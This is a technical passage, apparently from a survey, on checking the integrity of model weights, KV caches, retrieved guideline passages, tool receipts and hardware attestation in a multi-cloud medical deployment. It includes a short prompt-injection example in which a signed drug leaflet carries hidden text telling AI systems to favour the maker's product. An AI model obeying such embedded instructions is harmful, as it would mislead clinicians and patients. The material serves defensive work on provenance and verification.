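Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry moves the hashing from the CPU to the GPU, which can run many thousands of small tasks at once. Some loading systems, such as NVIDIA's GPUDirect, save time by copying weights from storage straight into GPU memory, and a check on the CPU would require sending the data there too.

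Sentry uses two kernels, which are small programs that a GPU runs in many parallel threads. In the block-hash kernel, each thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes. The reduction kernel then combines the digests in pairs. Each group of 512 threads uses its fast shared memory to reduce 1,024 digests to one, and Sentry runs the kernel again on the results until only the root remains. The firm's 70 GB would produce 8.5 million digests and need three rounds of reduction.

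The weights do not sit in GPU memory as one continuous file. PyTorch, the software library that Sentry works with, puts each tensor wherever it finds room, so the layers end up scattered. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of dealing with this:

- Coalesced hashing copies all the tensors into one continuous stretch of memory and hashes the copy.
- Per-layer hashing builds a separate tree for each tensor and combines the roots. It is the only variant that also gives a digest for each layer, so an auditor can see which layers a fine-tuning run changed.
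- In-place hashing leaves the tensors where they are and gives the threads a lookup table of addresses.

The copy makes coalesced hashing expensive in memory, as Gan and Ghodsi's measurements show.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Size in memory | Extra memory, coalesced | Extra memory, per-layer | Extra memory, in-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 60 million | 932 | 270 MB | 270 MB | 2 MB | 4 MB |
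| BERT | 109 million | 199 | 538 MB | 538 MB | 4 MB | 4 MB |
| GPT2 | 124 million | 149 | 1,077 MB | 1,077 MB | 8 MB | 6 MB |
| VGG19 | 143 million | 38 | 1,077 MB | 1,077 MB | 8 MB | 6 MB |
| GPT2-XL | 1.6 billion | 581 | 8,623 MB | 8,623 MB | 54 MB | 54 MB |

The main tests ran on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. In-place hashing was usually the fastest and per-layer hashing usually the slowest, especially for ResNet152, which has 932 layers. Signing the list of digests on the GPU added about 9 milliseconds when the list held a single digest and up to 38 milliseconds when it held one per layer.

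The headline 269-fold speedup over the CPU is for hashing GPT2-XL with SHA-3. Most published manifests use SHA-256, for which the gain on the same card ranged from 1.1-fold to about 30-fold. The gain is smaller largely because recent Intel and AMD processors have special instructions that make the CPU faster at SHA-256. On an A100, a data-centre GPU with faster memory, the gain for GPT2-XL with SHA-256 reached 52.4-fold. All four GPU types in the comparison computed identical digests, which matters to a firm whose two clouds may use different cards.

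The CPU in these comparisons had 64 cores, but the baseline was Sigstore's ordinary signing procedure, which hashes the model sequentially. A fairer baseline would spread the hashing over the cores, as in Schrock's best time for Falcon-7B, which works out at about 8.5 GB/s. If the A100 really hashes 52 times as fast as a 2 GB/s core, it reaches about 105 GB/s, roughly 12 times the speed of the parallel CPU. The same estimate for the A6000 gives a factor of 7. These figures are rough because the machines differ. With storage that supplies 5 GB/s, both the GPU and the parallel CPU would finish hashing as the last weights arrived.

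The speedup also doesn't keep growing with model size. It rises from ResNet152 to GPT2-XL partly because a small model has too few blocks to keep the GPU busy. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, which already fill the GPU, so a bigger model would only take longer to hash. At 105 GB/s, the firm's 70 GB would take about 0.7 seconds on a GPU with room for it. In-place hashing would need roughly 440 MB of extra memory, but coalesced hashing would need another 70 GB, which rules it out on an 80 GB card.

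A model a hundred times the size of GPT2-XL, at the same precision, would take up 862 GB and need at least eleven of these 80 GB cards. Each card would hash only its own share, which takes about 0.8 seconds for 80 GB, however large the whole model is. The cards would then exchange a few digests to compute the root. Gan and Ghodsi did not test this. Their largest model had 1.6 billion parameters, so the estimate holds only if hashing stays as fast on much fuller cards.

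### The gap between checking and using

A fast check doesn't protect weights that someone changes afterward. In a common arrangement, Cloud B downloads the model to a local disk, and a signing tool reads and verifies the files. The serving software then reads the files again and loads the weights through main memory onto the GPU, where they stay for days or weeks. The time-of-check gap opens as soon as the signing tool finishes. Someone who controls the disk can swap a file before the serving software reads it, and the server will load the swapped file even though its logs show that verification passed.

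Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models inside TEEs, closes the part of the gap that lies between the disk and the server's memory. It uses dm-verity, a Linux kernel component that Android phones have long used to detect tampering with their system files. Tinfoil packs the model's files into a read-only disk image and builds a Merkle tree over its 4 KB blocks. The kernel receives the expected root of the tree when it starts, in a setting that the TEE's measurement covers. Whenever the serving software reads a block, the kernel hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match the expected root, the software gets a read error instead of the data. Because the kernel checks every read, an attacker can no longer swap the files after they pass a check. The serving software needs no changes.

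The tree makes the image about 0.8% larger, because a 4 KB block holds 128 digests of 32 bytes and each level of the tree is therefore 1/128 the size of the one below. Building the image for a 554 GB model took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, which Tinfoil has to do only once per version. With dm-verity, loading a model that was not already in memory took about 80% longer on a fast solid-state disk. If Cloud A normally loads the firm's model in 10 seconds, it would need 18. Tinfoil expects an improvement in Linux 6.19 to speed up such reads by about 35%. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, so it doesn't slow down answers but can't detect later changes.

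Intel's October 2025 proposal, by two researchers who also co-wrote Atlas, covers the next step, in which the weights move from main memory to the GPU. They argue that the CPU is the wrong place to check the weights, because an attacker with access to the connection or to GPU memory can still alter them after the check succeeds and before the GPU uses them. They propose hashing the weights on the GPU after they arrive, inside a protected zone that covers both processors. They say this eliminates the gap between checking the weights and using them.

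The argument about the transfer is sound, but "eliminated" goes too far. Hashing on the GPU shows that the right weights arrived. The GPU then reads those weights again for every token it generates, perhaps for weeks, and the proposal itself lists memory corruption and rogue devices that write to GPU memory among the threats. To detect later changes, the software would have to repeat the hash, as one of the sample commands does every 30 seconds. For the firm's model, at 0.7 seconds per hash, that would take up a little over 2% of the GPU's time, and an attacker who restored the original weights before the next check would still go undetected.

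For models too large for the GPU's memory, the proposal uses a streaming method that loads one chunk, hashes it, frees the memory and moves on to the next. The GPU must load each chunk again to use it, and the second copy could differ from the one that was hashed. Spreading the model over several GPUs avoids this problem because every chunk stays in the GPU memory where it was hashed.

The protected zone in this design does not exist yet. It depends on TDX Connect, which extends Intel's TEE to GPUs and other devices, and the proposal lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities. Until these are available, the hashing software runs on a machine that Cloud B controls, and Cloud B could replace it with a program that always reports success. Sentry has the same limitation, since Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the verification is honest.

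The proposal also gives no evidence for its claim that it would cut the check of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. Its section on performance results is an empty heading, and it has no table of measurements elsewhere. Its estimates of CPU hashing time are inconsistent. One is that hashing 100 GB can take several minutes, but another, 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB, implies 36 to 72 seconds for 100 GB. The theoretical limit it gives for the GPU, up to 3 TB/s, is the speed of the memory. SHA-256 puts each 64-byte block through 64 rounds with many operations in each, so arithmetic may well limit hashing to a lower speed.

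The sample code reintroduces the gap. The PyTorch loader reads the model file and sends the contents to the GPU for hashing, then reopens the file to load the weights into main memory, so an attacker could change the file between the two reads. It also marks the model as verified once it has computed a digest, and checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys. These are abbreviated examples, and a finished product could hash and use the same copy. But a developer who pasted the loader into a server would still have the old weakness, even though the check would be faster.

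### When two correct digests disagree

An operator who adopts one of these methods will find that the digest doesn't match the manifest, even if the weights haven't changed. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, a 2025 release of the signing tool, works with a digest for each file. A Merkle root differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file because the software feeds the bytes to the hash function in a different arrangement. Two Merkle roots also differ if the trees use different block sizes or pad the last block differently. Sentry's default block size is 8,192 bytes and Tinfoil's is 4,096, and Tinfoil's root covers a whole disk image, including its directory structure.

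Sentry puts its digests in the same in-toto statement, signing envelope and Sigstore bundle that OMS uses, so the formats are compatible but the digests are not. The medical firm can solve this by computing every kind of digest its clouds will need at the time of signing, and signing them all together with the exact recipe for each tree. Otherwise, Cloud A has to verify the files normally first and then compute the root itself, and anyone who later relies on that root has to trust Cloud A's calculation. For public models, Tinfoil lets anyone check the root by downloading the same version, rebuilding the disk image with Tinfoil's open-source tool and comparing the result.

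Conversion in memory is harder to handle. The header of a weight file, which lists the tensors' names and shapes, never reaches the GPU. Serving software may also change the number format, join several tensors into one, or rearrange the weights to suit a particular GPU. The model still produces nearly the same answers, but a hash of the GPU's memory doesn't match anything the developer or the medical firm has signed. Some loaders need the file converted even earlier. According to NVIDIA's comparison of model loaders, CoreWeave's Tensorizer requires the operator to convert the weights from safetensors, the usual file format, into its own format.

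Hashing the weights before conversion solves the mismatch but reopens the time-of-check gap. Hashing them afterwards keeps the gap small but needs a reference value for the converted weights, and that value may change with the serving software version, the GPU type and the number of GPUs sharing the model. A trusted party would have to convert the weights once for each combination and sign the result, as Cloud B does in record R6 of the lineage. If the customer distrusts Cloud B, the medical firm or an independent party has to do this instead. The conversions are usually deterministic, so a second party could at least repeat them to check the result.

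### Checks inside the chip

Software is too slow to check all the weights every time the GPU uses them. A conventional model reads nearly all its weights to generate one token for one user. Reading 70 GB of weights from memory at 3 TB/s takes 23 milliseconds, while hashing them at 105 GB/s takes 0.7 seconds, so a full check for each token would make the model about 30 times slower. Checking the weights on every use therefore has to happen in hardware, as the data enters the chip.

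Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SILK*, designed a guard of this kind for accelerators (chips that specialise in running AI models) that use low-precision weights. Their design trusts nothing outside the chip, including the memory that holds the weights. The established method is to store a message authentication code beside each stretch of data. The code is a short check value, like a digest, that nobody can compute without a secret key. Reading the codes along with the weights takes up scarce memory bandwidth. Longer stretches need fewer codes, but the chip then has to wait longer before it can use any of the data.

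SILK hides most of the check values in the weights themselves. It divides 4-bit weights into units of 256 bytes, which hold 512 weights each. The lowest bit of a weight matters least to the model, so the 512 lowest bits, written $z_j$ for unit $j$, can carry a hidden check. They have to satisfy

$$H z_j = c_j$$

where $c_j$ is a check value of 36 bits that the chip computes with its key, $H$ is a secret table of zeros and ones with 36 rows and 512 columns, and the arithmetic is modulo 2. This sets 36 conditions on 512 bits, so a huge number of solutions exist, and the software looks for one that does little harm to the model. It does this during quantisation, so that it can adjust later weights to make up for the bits it has flipped.

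Inserting the check changes the data it is meant to protect. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by computing $c_j$ from the upper bits of unit $j$ and from all the earlier units, including their lowest bits. The lowest bits of unit $j$ enter the calculation only with unit $j+1$, so a forged bit that passes one check affects the next. In the fastest setting, the chip waits for one further unit to pass before it computes with the data. It holds back the results until it has also verified a 128-bit code at the end of each 8 KB segment, and discards them if that check fails. The chip locks a key after 64 failures. By then, an attacker has about a one-in-a-billion chance of having introduced altered weights into a calculation, and a negligible chance of having extracted a result from the chip.

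SILK raised average perplexity by less than 0.4% in every 4-bit model tested, up to 14 billion parameters. On TinyLlama, putting the checks in fixed bit positions raised perplexity by 29.5%, while SILK's method of choosing the bits raised it by 0.07%. Reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B took 0.41% longer with SILK than with no guard, compared with 1.95% longer for a similar design with separate codes. SILK's checking circuits took up about 28% more area than that design's.

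These results come from a simulated circuit with a small test accelerator, and no GPU on sale contains the guard. The 0.41% figure applies when the chip reads 4 bytes per clock cycle. Qi and colleagues laid out the circuit for 600 MHz, which gives 2.4 GB/s, over a thousand times slower than a data-centre GPU's memory. Such a GPU would need many guards running in parallel, and nobody has shown how much overhead they would add. A phone or bedside device is a more plausible first use.

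SILK also makes the problem of mismatched digests worse. Embedding the checks alters the weights, so the file no longer has the digest that the developer or the medical firm published. The security analysis assumes a separate key for each device, and the embedding must be repeated for each key. Each embedding takes about twice as long as ordinary quantisation with the same method. A hundred chips would hold a hundred slightly different versions of the model. The provenance would depend on a signed record from whoever ran the embedding tool, which SILK assumes to be honest.

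### The key-value cache

A model in use also depends on data that no manifest can list, because the server creates it while running. For every token in a prompt, the model computes vectors called keys and values. It needs them again for each later token, so the server keeps them in a key-value cache in GPU memory. Many requests begin with the same text, such as the medical firm's system prompt, and serving software saves time by computing the keys and values for that text once and sharing them across requests. vLLM, the most widely used open-source serving software, does this by default. The cache is divided into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and one damaged block can affect every request that shares it.

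Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, studied the effect of a memory fault that changes a single bit in a shared block. Such faults can happen by accident, and an attacker might conceivably cause one, although nobody has demonstrated this against a chosen shared block. They simulated the faults in software on models with 8 billion parameters. In 176 of 2,400 trials the output became nonsense, which an operator would soon notice. In about 1,900 others, some or all of the answers changed but usually stayed fluent. In one, "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" in a description of an atom. Requests that began with a different text were unaffected, and the fault did not fade over the next 100 requests. In the hospital's case, the altered word could be a drug or a dose, and every check on the weights would still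 pass.

Their remedy is a checksum. When vLLM finishes computing a shared block, the added code hashes it with SHA-256 and stores the digest. Before each reuse it hashes the block again, and if the digests differ it discards the block and recomputes it from the prompt. The method caught all 120 faults in a test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without faults. The server produced 13.80 tokens per second with the checksums and 13.69 without. The checksums can't have made the server faster, so the difference is noise and their overhead was too small to measure.

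That result is weak evidence of how a busy server would perform. Yamamoto and Matsuura sent one request at a time to a small machine whose CPU and GPU share the same memory. The common text filled only six reusable blocks of about 2.25 MB, which a CPU core can hash in roughly 7 milliseconds, while an answer of up to 128 tokens took more than nine seconds. A system prompt of 2,000 tokens would fill 125 blocks, which would take about 0.15 seconds to hash for each request, and on an ordinary server the data would first have to travel from the GPU to the CPU. With dozens of requests arriving every second, the checks could easily become the bottleneck unless the GPU did the hashing.

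A short time-of-check gap remains here too, because a fault can occur after the CPU checks a block and before the GPU reads it. The checksum limits the damage to one batch of requests. vLLM's maintainers nevertheless declined the patch, saying the threat was not plausible in current deployments.

Ordinary programming errors are a more immediate danger to the cache. Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KVGUARD*, collected 29 past bugs in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, that damaged cached data or gave a request the wrong blocks without crashing the server. In one, a request wrote its data into a block that other requests were sharing. Their tool records which requests may read or write each block and whether the block has been written to, and checks each step against those records. It detected all 29 bugs, found 8 new ones and raised no false alarms.

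A checksum would miss some of these. If a bug makes the server look up the wrong block, the block's digest may be correct even though the answer draws on another customer's prompt. Cheong and colleagues intend their tool for testing, although it slowed token generation by only 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang with a 14-billion-parameter model. Cloud B could run the tool on each new version of its serving software before deployment.

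## Verifying the data that enters at inference

The medical firm can sign its model's weights once because they stay the same for months, but the text in a prompt changes with every question. The drug guidelines come from many publishers, who revise them on their own schedules. Before a passage reaches the model, software extracts the text from the original file, cuts it into chunks of a few hundred words, and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning. Vector databases store and search these embeddings, and the software may also summarise the passages it finds. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that these databases often carry little information about how far to trust each item.

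### A digest that ignores order

An ordinary hash of a collection changes if the items arrive in a different order, and so does a Merkle root. An order-independent hash avoids this by hashing each item separately and adding up the results:

$$D(\{M_1,\dots,M_k\}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h(M_i) \bmod q$$

Here $h(M_i)$ is the digest of item $i$, and taking the remainder after division by $q$ keeps the total at a fixed length.

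Suppose $q$ is 100 and three guideline passages hash to 37, 85 and 54. In any order, they add up to 176, so the digest of the set is 176 mod 100 = 76. If the publisher replaces the second passage with one that hashes to 12, the firm subtracts 85 from the digest and adds 12, which gives 3. Hashing the new set from scratch gives the same digest, since 37 + 12 + 54 = 103 and 103 mod 100 = 3.

Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes a real version called LtHash. Each item's digest is a list of 1,024 16-bit numbers, and the software adds these lists position by position, modulo 65,536. Facebook uses LtHash for a configuration database whose updates pass from server to server. The central distributor signs the new digest after each update, so a server that missed 50 updates can apply them all and check one signature. A Merkle tree would also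 work, but every server would have to keep the whole tree in memory to update it quickly. Cloud C could use LtHash to keep its copy of the guideline library in sync with the firm's.

According to the Lib.rs page for a Rust version of LtHash, adding the same item 65,536 times produces a collision because the total returns to its starting value. Hashing each item together with a unique index prevents this, and the items can still arrive in any order as long as each keeps its index.

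### How long the digest must be

Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's GPU hashing system, checks data sets with a lattice hash of the same design as LtHash, but its digest is only 64 bytes long, compared with 2,048 bytes for Facebook's. *Homomophic Hashes* (2022) cites an estimate of 200 bits of security for the longer digest, meaning that an attack would take about $2^{200}$ steps. The estimate comes from the 2019 paper by Lewi and colleagues that specified LtHash.

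The difference matters because addition gives an attacker an opening that an ordinary hash does not. Someone who has altered one item can search for changes to other items that cancel out the effect on the total. Wagner, in *A Generalized Birthday Problem*, showed that this takes about $2^{2\sqrt{n}}$ steps for a digest of $n$ bits, if the attacker can change as many items as the method needs. Tang, Sun and Gong (2025), in *On the Regularity of the Generalized Birthday Problem*, found a faster attack, of about $\sqrt{n}\cdot 2^{\sqrt{2n}}$ steps, on hashes that give every item an index. Applied to the two lengths, the formulas give:

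| Digest | Bits | Wagner's attack | Tang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, 64 bytes | 512 | $2^{45}$ steps | $2^{37}$ steps |
| LtHash, 2,048 bytes | 16,384 | $2^{256}$ steps | $2^{188}$ steps |

A GPU that performed a billion steps per second would need about ten hours for $2^{45}$ steps, though the formulas leave out constant factors. Wagner's best case for 512 bits involves about three million altered items, but an attacker can use fewer. With 32,768 altered items, the attack takes about $2^{47}$ steps, or less than two days on the same GPU, and needs several terabytes of working storage. In a set of photographs, the attacker could make the variants by changing pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. *Wagner's k-Tree Revisited* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has since reduced the memory that such attacks need when they use many items.

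The attacker does not need to have prepared the original data either. *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha, 2016) points out that, for any hash of this type, matching an existing digest is no harder than finding two sets with the same digest. An intruder at a hub could therefore alter an honest provider's data set and leave the signed digest valid. Sentry's 64-byte setting can catch accidental damage, but it is too short to stop a determined attacker.

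With 2,048 bytes the attack is far from feasible, but the longer digest takes more computation. It is also large relative to the data in Sentry's tests, which use CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. Each image is 3,072 bytes, so its digest would be two-thirds as large as the image. Maitin-Shepard and colleagues offer a shorter alternative that adds points on an elliptic curve instead of ordinary numbers. It needs about 256 bits for 128-bit security, and their software processed over 3 million items per second on a 4 GHz Intel processor.

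### Sentry's tests on mixed data

A training set often combines data from several providers, and the software shuffles it, so one batch may contain items from all of them. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, therefore keeps a separate running sum for each provider. As a batch reaches the GPU, Sentry sorts the items by source, hashes them and adds the results to the right sums. After the last batch, it compares each provider's sum with that provider's signed digest.

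The experiments used 50,000 CIFAR10 images and about 40,000 text items from HellaSwag, a language test, with 16 sources. The whole data pipeline ran up to 27 times as fast as a CPU version for images and up to 10 times as fast for text. Only part of that gain comes from faster hashing, because Sentry also moved other work, such as resizing and rotating the images, to the GPU. A more informative measure is the share of time spent on authentication, which in batches of 32 fell from 41% to 13% for images and from 76% to 5% for text. Going from 1 source to 128 increased authentication time by 15%, and checking 128 signatures at the end took 128 milliseconds.

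A running sum can't block a bad item in the first batch, because the sum is complete only after the last batch. By then the model has trained on the item or used it to answer a question. A failed check also doesn't show which item was wrong. Gan and Ghodsi estimate that a signed list with a digest for every item would add 5% to 6.5% to the size of these data sets. Software could check each item against such a list before using it, though the pipeline they tested doesn't do this.

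The design as described has another gap. The digest of an image covers only its pixels, and the label is stored separately. Someone could swap the labels "cat" and "dog" without changing the digest, so a provider should hash each item together with its label.

A more basic limitation is that the application can't use the sum to check retrieved passages without reading the rest of the library. A question about one heart drug may return five passages out of a million, so each passage needs its own digest. The sum suits a nightly check of Cloud C's copy. PAL*M, a system for attesting the properties of models, also uses multiset hashing.

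### One passage from publisher to prompt

Suppose a guideline publisher signs a PDF on dosing in kidney failure. The medical firm checks the signature, prepares the text and stores it with Cloud C. By the time a passage reaches the prompt, it has gone through these steps:

| Step | What the software now holds | What can tie it to the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The PDF | The publisher's signature |
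| Extraction and chunking | 400 pieces of text | A signed digest of each chunk |
| Embedding | One vector per chunk | Recomputing the vector from the text |
| Indexing at Cloud C | A graph that links similar vectors | A signed root for the index |
| Search | Five passages | A Merkle proof for each passage, and a proof of the search |
| Summary, if any | New text | A signed record of the inputs |

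The publisher's signature stops applying at extraction, just as the developer's does when the firm quantises the weights. The firm can preserve the link by signing the chunks, along with a record of the PDF they came from. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) does something similar for recorded speech, and its scheme carries over easily to text. For chunk $i$ with text $t_i$, the firm would compute

$$d_i = H(\text{document} \,\|\, i \,\|\, t_i \,\|\, \text{settings})$$

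where $\|$ joins the parts together and the settings describe how the software cut the text. Including the document's name and the chunk's number prevents someone from passing off a paragraph on adult doses as part of the children's guideline. The firm builds a Merkle tree over the 400 digests and signs the root. Each chunk then needs a proof of nine digests, or 288 bytes. Even in a single tree over a million chunks, the proofs for five passages would come to only 3.2 KB, and the application could check them in well under a millisecond.

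*Privacy-Aware RAG* (2025) instead protects stored chunks with message authentication codes, the keyed check values SILK uses for weights. This works when the same party writes and reads the library, but it would not help the hospital check the firm, since anyone who holds the key can also create a valid code.

A chunk's signature doesn't cover its vector unless the firm includes it in the signed data, and even then the vector may be wrong. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) examines signed "knowledge packs", bundles of text and optional ready-made vectors for offline use. If somebody chooses the vectors to steer the search and then signs the pack, the signature is valid. A harmless paragraph could come up for every question about kidneys, or the correct dosing table could never come up. The application can recompute the vectors of the five passages it receives and reject any stored vector that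 differs by more than a small rounding error. The firm has to recompute the vectors for the whole library before signing the index to detect passages hidden by false vectors.

Outdated passages can also pass the signature check. A 2023 guideline keeps its valid signature after the publisher lowers the dose in 2026, so Cloud C could still serve the old version. The packs in *Signed but Steerable* have version numbers that can only increase and a public log of changes. One key is enough to add a chunk, but several editors must sign a change to an existing one.

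Summarizing a passage also breaks its link to the publisher's signature, since the publisher didn't sign the summary's wording. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that connect a model's final output to an earlier output through each transformation. The firm could use such records to show which text went into a summary, but not whether the summary kept the warning about kidney function. When a dose is involved, putting the original passage in the prompt is safer.

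### Checking that the cloud searched properly

A Merkle proof shows that a passage belongs to the library, but not that it was the best match, and Cloud C could save money by stopping its search early. Exact search is too slow for large libraries, so vector databases usually follow a graph from one vector to its neighbours, moving closer to the question at each step. The result is approximate, so a missing passage isn't evidence of cheating, and a customer has to check that the cloud followed the agreed procedure.

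The simplest way to verify a vector search is to have the cloud send every vector it examined, with Merkle proofs, so that the customer can repeat the search. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on embeddings of 3,072 numbers each in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*. The proof for one query was 77.61 MB, of which 93.1% was raw vectors, which works out to roughly 5,900 vectors.

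Their system, VIDA, avoids sending the vectors. The squared distance between a stored vector $x$ and the question's vector $q$ is

$$\|x-q\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|q\|^2 - 2\,x\cdot q$$

The customer knows $q$, and the library's owner has signed the length of $x$ and a short commitment to it (a value that fixes $x$ without containing it), so only the product $x\cdot q$ is missing. The cloud supplies this product for each vector it needs to compare exactly, along with one compact proof that all the products are correct. VIDA also arranges its Merkle tree to follow the search graph, so vectors that a search visits together share most of their proofs.

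For a query that returned 400 results, the fastest version of VIDA took 519 milliseconds, including the search, the transfer and the customer's check. An earlier system that sends raw vectors took 6,109 milliseconds. A version of the earlier system that also uses compressed vectors to rule out poor matches took 1,506 milliseconds, and is a fairer comparison. VIDA's time roughly halved for 25 results, so the hospital might wait about a quarter of a second. Preparing VIDA's index took more than five times as long as preparing the earlier system's, but the owner does this in advance.

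VIDA assumes that the library's owner is honest, which suits a firm that only rents storage from Cloud C. If a guideline supplier owns the index and wants to keep it secret, the customer needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Atlas: Efficient Verifiable Semantic Search* (Avramov, Lycklama et al., 2026) presents such a system, unrelated to the provenance framework of the same name described earlier. It produced a proof in 0.80 seconds for a search of a million vectors and in 1.98 seconds for 100 million. The proof for the smaller search was 16.5 KB, and the customer could check it in 40 milliseconds.

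Those vectors had only 128 numbers each. With realistic text embeddings in a full question-answering pipeline, a proof took 13.3 seconds. Shortening the embeddings to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered answer accuracy by 3.5 to 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. Atlas still clearly improves on earlier systems. On one processor thread, it needed 18.6 seconds for a search that took its closest rival, zkRAG, 51.5 seconds on a comparable chip.

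*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that answers immediately and produces a proof only if the customer challenges the result. Its proofs take 29.2 seconds in Atlas's comparison, which is acceptable for an auditor who challenges a small random sample but too slow for the doctor. This approach therefore deters a dishonest cloud without protecting any particular answer.

All these proofs refer to an index that someone committed to earlier. Avramov and colleagues explicitly leave open whether that index was well formed, so a supplier could build a biased index and still prove that it searched that index honestly. For a modest library, it would be much simpler for the firm to run the search itself and use Cloud C only to store signed text. The embeddings for fifty thousand chunks, at 3,072 numbers each, take up about 600 MB, which fits in an ordinary server's memory.

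### Outputs from tools and stored memories

A model may also request data from a tool, such as a program that looks up a patient's latest kidney result. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a useful record of this request must include the tool, the arguments, the result, and where the result went next. The destination matters if a number from one tool becomes the input to another.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a low-overhead way to record tool calls. The software around the model runs the tool and creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and digests of the input and output. It authenticates the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't invent a call and supply a valid receipt for it. The sample receipt also includes the number of results, but the authentication doesn't cover that field, so a verifier should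 recalculate the number from the output.

The hospital would need the secret key to check these receipts, and could then also forge them. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses public-key signatures, which anyone can check. It sorts information into seven kinds, including what the user stated, what a tool verified and what the model wrote. It provides no way to sign the model's prose or untrusted text that a tool brought back, so a web page does not gain a signature just because a trusted tool downloaded it.

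In both designs, the software that called the tool signs the receipt. If someone altered the kidney result before it arrived, the receipt would record the wrong number. To make such a change detectable, the laboratory's system would have to sign the result, with the patient's identifier and the time, before sending it.

Commercial support is patchy. *Beyond Training* (2026) counts two of four large vendors as offering signatures connected with tool calls. Its main example is Anthropic, which signs the model's reasoning so that its own service can recognise it when a customer sends it back. Amazon's Bedrock logs calls but doesn't sign each one. Neither gives the hospital a signed copy of what a tool returned.

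Assistants that keep notes between sessions need the same protection, since a false note can affect answers for months. *MutMem* (2026) checks each stored memory's signature, content and history before releasing it, and does not release it if the requested evidence fails. It computes a Merkle root over the ordered list of released memories, so an auditor can later confirm what the model received.

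### What a genuine source can still contain

As with models, a valid signature doesn't make the content correct. *Beyond the Document* (2026) also notes this limit. If a publisher signs a guideline that misprints 2.5 mg as 25 mg, the chunk will still match its digest, the vector will match the text, and the search proof will hold.

Hostile instructions can also pass a signature check. A model reads retrieved text and the user's question as one stream of words, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. This attack is called prompt injection. For example, a drug maker's signed leaflet might include a line, perhaps in white text on a white page, telling AI systems to recommend its product and leave out the alternatives. The leaflet would pass the check because the signature correctly identifies the drug maker. Signed web pages with reader comments are riskier, because the site's signature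 would cover text written by strangers.

Provenance helps mainly by letting the firm decide whose text may enter the prompt. The firm could accept dosing advice from three named publishers and allow other sources only for background. It should also log the digest of every passage it uses. When the publisher corrects the 25 mg error, the firm can search the log for the faulty passage's digest and warn each hospital that received an answer based on that passage.

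## Proving which model a machine is running

The hashing tools described so far run on machines that Cloud B controls, so their results are only as trustworthy as Cloud B. Remote attestation addresses this weakness because its signed evidence also identifies the program that did the hashing.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the roles in such a check. The hospital is the relying party, which decides whether to send its question. A verifier, which may be the hospital's own software or an outside service, checks the evidence. Intel and NVIDIA issue the certificates used to check the hardware's signatures, and the developer of the serving software usually supplies the reference values.

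### One attestation, step by step

Suppose Cloud B serves the medical firm's 70 GB model from a confidential virtual machine, which runs entirely inside a TEE. The processor has Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines, and the GPU is an NVIDIA H100 with 94 GB of memory. An attestation then goes as follows:

1. Cloud B starts the virtual machine. Intel's TDX module, which manages such machines, first computes a digest of the initial memory and stores it where Cloud B can't change it.
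2. The virtual machine boots in stages. Each stage hashes the next piece of software, such as the Linux kernel or vLLM, and adds the digest to a special register before running it. This is called measured boot.
3. The software opens an encrypted session with the GPU and requests the GPU's own signed report, which covers its firmware and settings, including whether confidential mode is on.
4. The software copies the weights into protected memory, hashes that copy, and sends the same copy to the GPU over the encrypted link. It keeps the digest.
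5. When the hospital opens a session, its software sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
6. The serving software combines the challenge with the weights' digest and two other values, and writes the result into a 64-byte field that Intel leaves free for such uses.
7. The processor collects the measurements and the free field in a report. The quoting enclave, a small protected program from Intel, confirms that the report is authentic and signs it with a key that an Intel certificate covers.
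8. The hospital's verifier checks the signatures and certificates from both chips, confirms that the challenge is the one just sent, and compares each measurement with its reference value.

The register in step 2 works like a chain. If $r$ is its current value and $d$ is the digest of the next component, the processor replaces $r$ with

$$r' = H(r \,\|\, d)$$

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that starts late in the boot can't erase the record of its own start.

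For step 6, one workable choice for the free field is

$$F = H(n \,\|\, h_W \,\|\, g \,\|\, k)$$

where $n$ is the hospital's challenge, $h_W$ the digest of the weights, $g$ a digest of the GPU's report, and $k$ the public key of the encrypted connection. The server sends these values along with the evidence, and the verifier hashes them again to see whether they give $F$. Including $k$ ties the evidence to the connection that will carry the question and not to some other session, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains.

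The processor signs whatever bytes the software put in the free field without examining the weights, so $h_W$ is credible only because the boot measurements identify the program that computed it. That program must also hash the same copy that it loads. Intel's sample loader reads the file twice, so it could produce a correctly signed digest of a file that the GPU isn't running.

### What the customer learns without the weights' digest

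Measured boot usually covers the software but not the model, because the weights are loaded from storage later. If the serving software leaves $h_W$ out of the free field, the hospital learns that genuine Intel and NVIDIA chips are running the expected version of vLLM, but not which model vLLM has loaded. Cloud B could load a 4-bit copy of the weights instead of the 8-bit one, and all the measurements would still match their reference values.

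Each of the other parts closes a different gap:

| Part left out | What Cloud B could do undetected |
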